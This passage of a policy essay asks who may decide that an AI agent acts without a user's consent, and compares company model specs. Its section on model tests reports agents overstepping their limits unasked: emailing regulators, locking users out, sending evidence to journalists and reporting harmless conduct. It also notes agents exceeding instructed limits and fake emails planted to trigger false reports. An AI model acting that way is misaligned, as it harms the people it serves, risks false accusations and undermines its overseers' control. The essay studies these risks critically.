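Better records could solve much of this. In the article, Aashis Luitel proposes that the agent provider turn each request into limits that other companies' systems can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show them to the user for approval. The provider would then digitally sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task. Rida describes European digital identity wallets that could carry a similar attestation, for example that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark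 Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records and would direct the US standards agency to find ways to verify a user's delegation. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the companies' systems.

A signed record can show that someone using Joan's account approved a $180 payment at 10:42, and that nobody altered the record afterwards. It can't show that Joan understood what the payment was for, or that she, rather than her relative, was holding the phone. Rida notes that mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate consent when an agent is involved. For instance, a faulty recommendation might cause a mistake, or a deceptive screen might amount to fraud.

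Approval prompts have the same weakness. In Yan's experiment on permission rules, participants sometimes approved actions that they had earlier said an agent should never take. Blanket terms are even weaker evidence of consent, because users click to accept them before anyone knows what the agent will do.

The click may also not be legally valid consent. For *Breaking the Illusion*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built software that checks web forms against the GDPR's conditions for consent, and ran it on 5,823 websites. It found violations on 94.1% of the consent forms it analyzed. Some forms made people accept marketing to book a product demonstration, and others did not explain how to withdraw consent. Each of those sites could presumably still produce a record of the user's click.

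A deployer could make its agent's log more accurate by recording the ground for each action as well as the approval. The entry for the electricity bill might be "consent: standing rule of March 3, up to $200". The entry for an unforeseen emergency call might be "emergency: fall detected, no answer for two minutes, no known refusal". An auditor could then check each entry against the conditions for that ground. If the log contained only "user accepted terms", the auditor could check only whether the user had clicked to accept them.

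### Solove's case for murky consent

*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024), the best defense of using the word "consent" loosely, begins by admitting that most online consent is a fiction. Solove argues that attempts to make it real are bound to fail, because people can't study the data practices of thousands of companies and a short notice leaves out what they would need to know. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he cannot confidently judge whether to use a smart doorbell.

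He adds that stricter consent rules can make matters worse. Europeans click "accept" on cookie banners to get rid of them, which gives companies documented consent that may embolden them to do more with the data. But if the law disregarded every poorly informed choice, the government would have to decide almost every use of personal data, even for people who gladly trade theirs for a discount.

Solove therefore proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving companies only a weak license that regulators could declare invalid. A company would have to ask in a more demanding way when the risks are higher, and could never trick people into consenting. It would also have to respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society. If Joan clicks "I agree", her mail assistant could look for bills, because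 she expects that, but the deployer could not train its next model on her letters merely because the terms mentioned training.

Some evidence suggests that unread terms can reflect what people expect. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2013) reports a field experiment in which Facebook users guessed many of the site's terms correctly but were too optimistic about a few. The paper proposes that courts presume such unexpectedly bad terms unenforceable unless the company disclosed them more prominently. Loose consent might then be good enough for the terms users expect. In an invited reply to Solove, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy (2024) argues instead for making consent more meaningful.

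Solove's duties are a good idea, but they make the word "consent" largely unnecessary. If a use is lawful only when it is expected, loyal and reasonably safe, those conditions provide most of its justification. They resemble a fiduciary's duties combined with the weighing of legitimate interests. Joan's click still matters where she has a real option to refuse, and can then count as ordinary consent.

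Using the word "consent" also creates a problem that Solove's proposal would not solve. He wants companies to feel uncertain about what murky consent permits, but Joan would see only that she had agreed. The fine-print experiments suggest that this could discourage her from complaining, and his system depends on vigorous enforcement. Joan's murky consent also does not cover Ruth, who clicked nothing. Solove limits his argument to privacy, so it does not justify an agent spending money on the basis of a vague clause.

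His proposal is most persuasive in the United States, where many privacy laws rely on consent and have no general equivalent of legitimate interests. A company there may have no other legal category for a harmless use of data, and adding his duties would be much better than treating silence as full agreement. Legislators could enact the same duties and call the resulting permission something other than consent.

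Deployers can already use accurate language. Joan's deployer could write, "We search your mail for bills, and you can turn this off." If it has confirmed that the reporting law applies to it, it could add, "The law requires us to report suspected theft from vulnerable adults, even if you ask us not to."

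## Who may decide that an exception to consent applies

Suppose that on the night Joan falls, the agent logs "emergency: fall detected, no answer for two minutes, no known refusal". An auditor can check the next morning whether those facts justified calling an ambulance, but someone has to decide at 3 a.m. whether the emergency exception applies. It is not obvious that a company may leave that decision to software.

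### Three separate claims

A deployer that lets its agent act without consent relies on three claims:

1. A ground other than consent applies to the situation.
2. Some person or organization is entitled to invoke that ground.
3. That person or organization may let an AI agent decide when to invoke it.

A person may lack the authority to apply an exception to consent even when its conditions are met, and someone who has that authority may be unable to delegate it to software. A court may order a man with infectious tuberculosis into isolation, but a neighbor who correctly believes that he is infectious may not lock him in his apartment. The judge may not delegate the hearing to software unless the law allows it.

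How hard it is to say who may decide depends on the ground for the exception. Almost anyone may invoke an emergency, just as anyone may pull a stranger out of the path of a bus, so when Joan falls, only the software's role is in doubt. A public mandate usually belongs to a named office or profession, so a deployer must show that the law covers the deployer itself before asking whether its agent may decide.

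OpenAI's rules have separated the question of whether there is a ground for reporting from the question of who may act on it. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, barred them from whistleblowing on their own initiative (OpenAI, 2025). The same passage noted that OpenAI itself may refer imminent threats to the police after human review.

### Three positions

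Under an **instructions-only** rule, the agent does what its principals tell it to do and reports problems to them, but it never acts on an exception by itself. People can predict what such an agent will do, so they can safely give it more access. Joan can connect her bank account without wondering whom the agent might tell about it. A person also makes every contested decision and can explain it, apologize for it or lose a job over it. The agent can still openly decline a task, as a human agent can resign.

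Under **advance approval**, an accountable body defines a class of cases in which the agent may act without asking. The eCall system, required in new car models in the EU since 2018, works similarly. After a serious crash, it dials the emergency number and sends the car's location without asking the driver, who may be unconscious. Legislators could take time to hear from experts and debate in public before deciding what triggers the call and which data it sends, so the system only has to recognize a crash.

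**Independent judgment.** The agent may act on its own assessment when the stakes are high enough, even if nobody approved that kind of action. No list of approved exceptions covers every danger, and most people would condemn a human assistant who let a child drown because his instructions did not mention rescue. Society also relies on employees' consciences. A company that falsifies safety data needs its technicians and accountants to keep quiet, and any of them might go to the authorities. If the company replaces them with agents that never contact outsiders, the fraud is less likely to be exposed. Telling the principal does not help when the principal is committing the fraud.

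### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train them. The document names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but operators cannot instruct Claude to work against its users. For example, Claude should direct a user to emergency services when life is at risk, even if the operator has told it not to.

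Claude may disagree with any of its principals, including Anthropic. It may raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It may not express disagreement through deception, sabotage or resistance to being shut down. If a principal with the authority to do so has set up a channel for reporting certain concerns, Claude may use it.

Anthropic accepts in principle that Claude could report severe human misconduct to outsiders without authorization once it had exhausted other options. For now, it wants Claude to basically rule this out because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has made no arrangements for such reports from an AI. Anthropic concedes that an exemplary human professional might act differently.

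### The OpenAI Model Spec

OpenAI published the latest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. An instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level:

| Level | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation |
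| System | Rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds a product with the model |
| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |

Emails and web pages that the model reads have no authority at all unless someone higher up grants it.

The 2025 version also required an agent to stay within an agreed scope covering what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. OpenAI allowed no exceptions, even for an action that seemed to be in the user's best interest. The agent could ask for a wider scope, but OpenAI warned that constant requests would teach users to confirm everything automatically.

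Within that scope, the agent had to limit side effects, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files, and prefer reversible steps that disrupted users and non-users as little as possible. In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved this principle from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. The change matters most for people like Ruth, because Joan could relax a rule that also protects her friends. OpenAI still asks models in the new Spec to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

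*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take on more consequential work, OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. But the Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Enoch places much the same limit on hypothetical consent, which cannot protect a person's right to have the final say.

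### Microsoft's draft code

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

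THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. By that standard, if an agent could pay Joan's overdue electricity bill only by exceeding its permissions, it should leave the bill unpaid and tell her.

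All three companies are close to the instructions-only position, but for different reasons. Anthropic's rule against unauthorized reporting depends largely on how good Claude's judgment is now, so better judgment would weaken the case for it. OpenAI's concern for human agency would remain even if its models predicted people's wishes perfectly. Microsoft's priority on human control would also remain if its models improved, because a more capable model is no easier to overrule.

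The companies wrote these rules for themselves, so none of the rules counts as advance approval by an accountable body. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs.

### When models contacted the authorities

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Some tests placed the model in simulated companies where it could send email and use a command line, and where the files suggested serious wrongdoing. In one simulation, a drug company appeared to be falsifying safety data from a clinical trial. The model reported this by email to the FDA and the inspector general of the US health department, although nobody had asked it to. In other cases, it locked users out of systems or sent evidence to journalists.

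In the tests, Opus 4 had unusually free access to tools and instructions to act boldly and follow its conscience. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said at the time that the model did not behave this way in normal use. The tests show what Opus 4 could do when its instructions encouraged initiative, not how often a mail assistant like Joan's would report someone. But deployers sometimes tell agents to "take initiative", and Anthropic advised caution with such instructions in work that might look unethical.

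Later tests covered newer models and more companies. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to run another through scenarios and a third to score the transcripts. Its researchers used Petri to study whistleblowing and found that the models' behavior depended on how much freedom they had and whether the company's leaders took part in the wrongdoing. Some models also tried to report conduct explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were responding more to a familiar story about corporate misconduct than to actual harm.

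*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised its rate substantially. Giving it a more complex task lowered the rate, as did giving it more tools and a detailed workflow, which provided obvious alternatives to reporting.

These results weaken the case for independent judgment. The decision to report a fraud should depend on the evidence and the harm, not on how busy the agent is or whether a deployer added a sentence about morality. Human employees are also inconsistent in this way, but if one reported a candy maker for using sugar, a colleague would soon tell her that she had misunderstood.

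### EU-Agent-Bench

An agent that decides whether an exception to consent applies has to apply the law correctly. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often agents follow EU law when a user makes an innocent request. It contains 600 requests, expanded from 60 originals, with 100 in each of six areas: data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection.

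Each agent worked for a fictional organization in the EU and could complete the request either lawfully or unlawfully. Software checked the agent's tool settings against a list of unlawful choices, each backed by a legal citation. A single unlawful setting made the whole response count as unlawful. The researchers ran every request ten times with each of seven models.

| Model | Lawful responses |
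|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% |

The order of the models means little, because the margins of error are about eight to ten percentage points in each direction. Larger models did not do consistently better, as the three Qwen models show. Lichkovski and colleagues tried giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the law as a remedy, but it made a negligible difference.

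The benchmark has serious limitations. The generated variations were worse than the original requests, and in one area agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, so the researchers discarded the other trials. They judged only each agent's first response, so agents had no chance to ask a question or correct themselves. All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores should not be read as rates for current agents.

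The failure of the added legal text is more informative than the scores, because it suggests that the agent had trouble noticing that a legal rule applied to its task. An agent must be able to notice this to judge whether it has a legal basis for acting. If Joan's agent records "vital interests" as its legal basis, that entry doesn't prove that the basis applies. However, Lichkovski and colleagues did not ask agents to identify a legal basis, and recognizing an unanswered fall alarm is easier than spotting an unlawful setting in a marketing tool. Their results are much stronger evidence against letting agents interpret the law in general than against letting them apply one precise rule that a lawyer has already checked.

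### Limited context, false evidence and shared mistakes

Anthropic's constitution lists several ways Claude's position differs from a human professional's. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or learn the wider circumstances, and it may have no colleague to consult. People may deliberately try to deceive it. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

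Joan's bank records show her nephew withdrawing $300 every Friday with her card. He may be stealing, or Joan may have asked him in person to buy her groceries and keep $50 for gas. The agent reads every email and payment but would not have heard that conversation. A social worker could visit Joan and check whether there is food in the refrigerator.

False evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose the nephew is stealing and wants to divert suspicion. He could use Joan's computer to fake emails in which her daughter demands money. Under OpenAI's rules, instructions in those emails would have no authority, but the agent could still believe the false claims in them. Once people know that agents report suspected thieves, anyone with access to a user's inbox can plant fake emails to try to get an enemy reported.

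A hypothetical example shows why shared mistakes matter. Suppose 10,000 companies use an unusual but legal accounting method, and any bookkeeper has a 1% chance of mistaking it for fraud. With a different human bookkeeper at each company, the authorities would receive about 100 false reports. If a second bookkeeper had to agree independently before each report, they would receive about one, because the chance of both making the mistake is 1% of 1%.

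Now suppose that all the companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of making this mistake. Most likely there would be no false reports, but if the model did make the mistake, the authorities would receive 10,000. Asking a second copy of the model to agree would hardly help, because it would probably make the same mistake. Real bookkeepers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks. And once someone discovers the model's mistake, its developer can correct every copy, which nobody can do with bookkeepers.

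### Delay, scale and absent people

Supporters of giving agents more discretion point out that human review takes time, and that if agents always waited for it, some injured people would die in the meantime. Agents also do far more work than people could check, often at night or in homes where nobody else is present.

In emergencies like Joan's fall, however, the lack of a person to decide is partly the deployer's choice. Companies that sell alarm pendants already employ operators who answer around the clock. If the deployer had 300,000 customers with fall sensors, each setting off one unanswered alarm a month, and an operator spent five minutes on each alarm, the work would take 25,000 hours a month. At $24 an hour, that would cost $600,000, or $2 per customer, before allowing for nights when many alarms arrive at once.

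The same solution wouldn't work for everything an agent reads. No company could pay people to search every customer's bank records for signs of theft, and customers would hate it if one did. An agent therefore has to select the cases that people examine, but it doesn't follow that it should also decide them, particularly when a few days' delay would do little harm. Even accurate software raises mostly false alarms when the danger is rare, as the earlier calculation about violent threats showed.

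Hiring more reviewers is a weaker answer to the objection about corrupt principals, because a company that falsifies data will not hire people to catch itself. But an agent can refuse to falsify anything even if it isn't allowed to contact the police. Legislators could also approve reporting in advance by requiring companies in risky industries to give their agents a channel to an outside inspector, whose staff would check the evidence before anyone acted on it.

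### The ambulance call and the report

| Position | Joan has fallen and does not answer | Bank records suggest that her nephew is stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | The agent calls an ambulance if its instructions cover falls, and otherwise alerts a person at the deployer | The agent tells Joan and reports the nephew only if she asks |
| Advance approval | The agent calls if the approved conditions are met | The agent tells Joan and, if the approved rules provide for it, refers the case to a trained reviewer |
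| Independent judgment | The agent calls if it thinks her life is in danger | The agent contacts the adult-protection office if it is convinced |

The instructions-only position handles the ambulance case well if the deployer asked Joan about falls during setup. If it did not, a strict reading of OpenAI's 2025 scope rule would keep the agent from calling an ambulance, even though the call was obviously in her interest. The deployer could solve this by instructing every agent to call when a user falls and does not respond. That would be close to advance approval, but nobody outside the company would have checked the rule.

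Under advance approval, a health regulator might specify two attempts to reach Joan, a two-minute wait, a check for any recorded refusal and a short list of facts for the dispatcher. However, this rule would not cover other emergencies. If Joan started sending messages that made no sense, which can be a sign of a stroke, an agent with independent judgment could call for help at once. But the regulator could cover most such cases by approving an action instead of listing dangers. The agent could then connect Joan to a human dispatcher, who would decide what to do, whenever it suspected a medical emergency and could not get a clear answer.

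The report is different because a mistake does more harm and waiting does less. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the harm of acting if it is not. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If the benefit of rescuing Joan is 50 times the harm of a wasted ambulance journey, calling is justified when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a false accusation does as much harm as a correct report does good, *p* must be above 50%. An agent that can't tell a thief from a nephew buying groceries may not be that confident. The formula also assumes that someone estimates *p*, *B* and *C* honestly. Under independent judgment the agent would estimate all three, so a single misunderstanding could distort the whole calculation.

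The formula also leaves out Joan's right to decide. If she is competent and learns that her nephew is stealing $300 a week, she may rather lose the money than lose him. The agent should therefore tell her first, even under the position that gives it the most discretion. Advance approval helps mainly when Joan may be unable to judge the situation, or when the nephew controls her phone and reads the agent's messages. In those cases, a trained person should decide whether to report, under a rule Joan heard about at setup.

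### What evidence would justify more discretion

Before a deployer lets an agent act on advance approval in a class of cases where it previously acted only on instructions, it should run a trial in which the agent records what it would do but takes no action. For suspected theft, participating customers could let investigators examine every case the agent would have referred and a random sample of those it would not have referred. The sample is needed to estimate how many thefts the agent missed. The trial should also include some cases with forged emails that incriminate an innocent relative, and others that describe something harmless, such as the sugar in the candy, in alarming language.

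The accuracy required depends on the class. An agent whose fall alerts are correct one time in ten may be accurate enough to call an ambulance, provided that the ambulance service can handle the extra calls, but it is far too unreliable to accuse anyone. The deployer also has to show that the agent stays within the class. Zhang and colleagues found that agents frequently exceeded limits that existed only in their instructions, and later GPT-5 models scored only in the mid-to-high 80s overall in OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the boundary where it can.

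Technical limits of this kind still need legal authority behind them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe that a company's own access controls may determine what an agent can reach but not what authority it acts under. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person, checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules as it works, and letting the responsible party revoke its authority. A register would make it easier to find out who is responsible for a false report, but the agent could not use a machine-readable rule to determine whether the emails it was reading were genuine.

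Letting an agent judge exceptions for itself, rather than act only on those approved in advance, would require much stronger evidence, because it would be acting in situations that nobody had defined. Outside experts would have to write new cases after the developer had finished training the model, and the agent would have to decide them well without showing signs that it recognized a test. Its decisions should stay the same when someone rewords the instructions or gives it more work. Different models should also fail on different cases, so that one could usefully check another. A good record of handling falls would add little to this evidence, because nobody could infer from it how well the agent handles fraud.

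Even excellent results would show only that the agent was usually right, as the neighbor was right about the man with tuberculosis. Before an agent could report people to a public authority on its own judgment, legislators would have to decide whether to allow such reports, who would investigate them, and who would compensate anyone the agent falsely accused.
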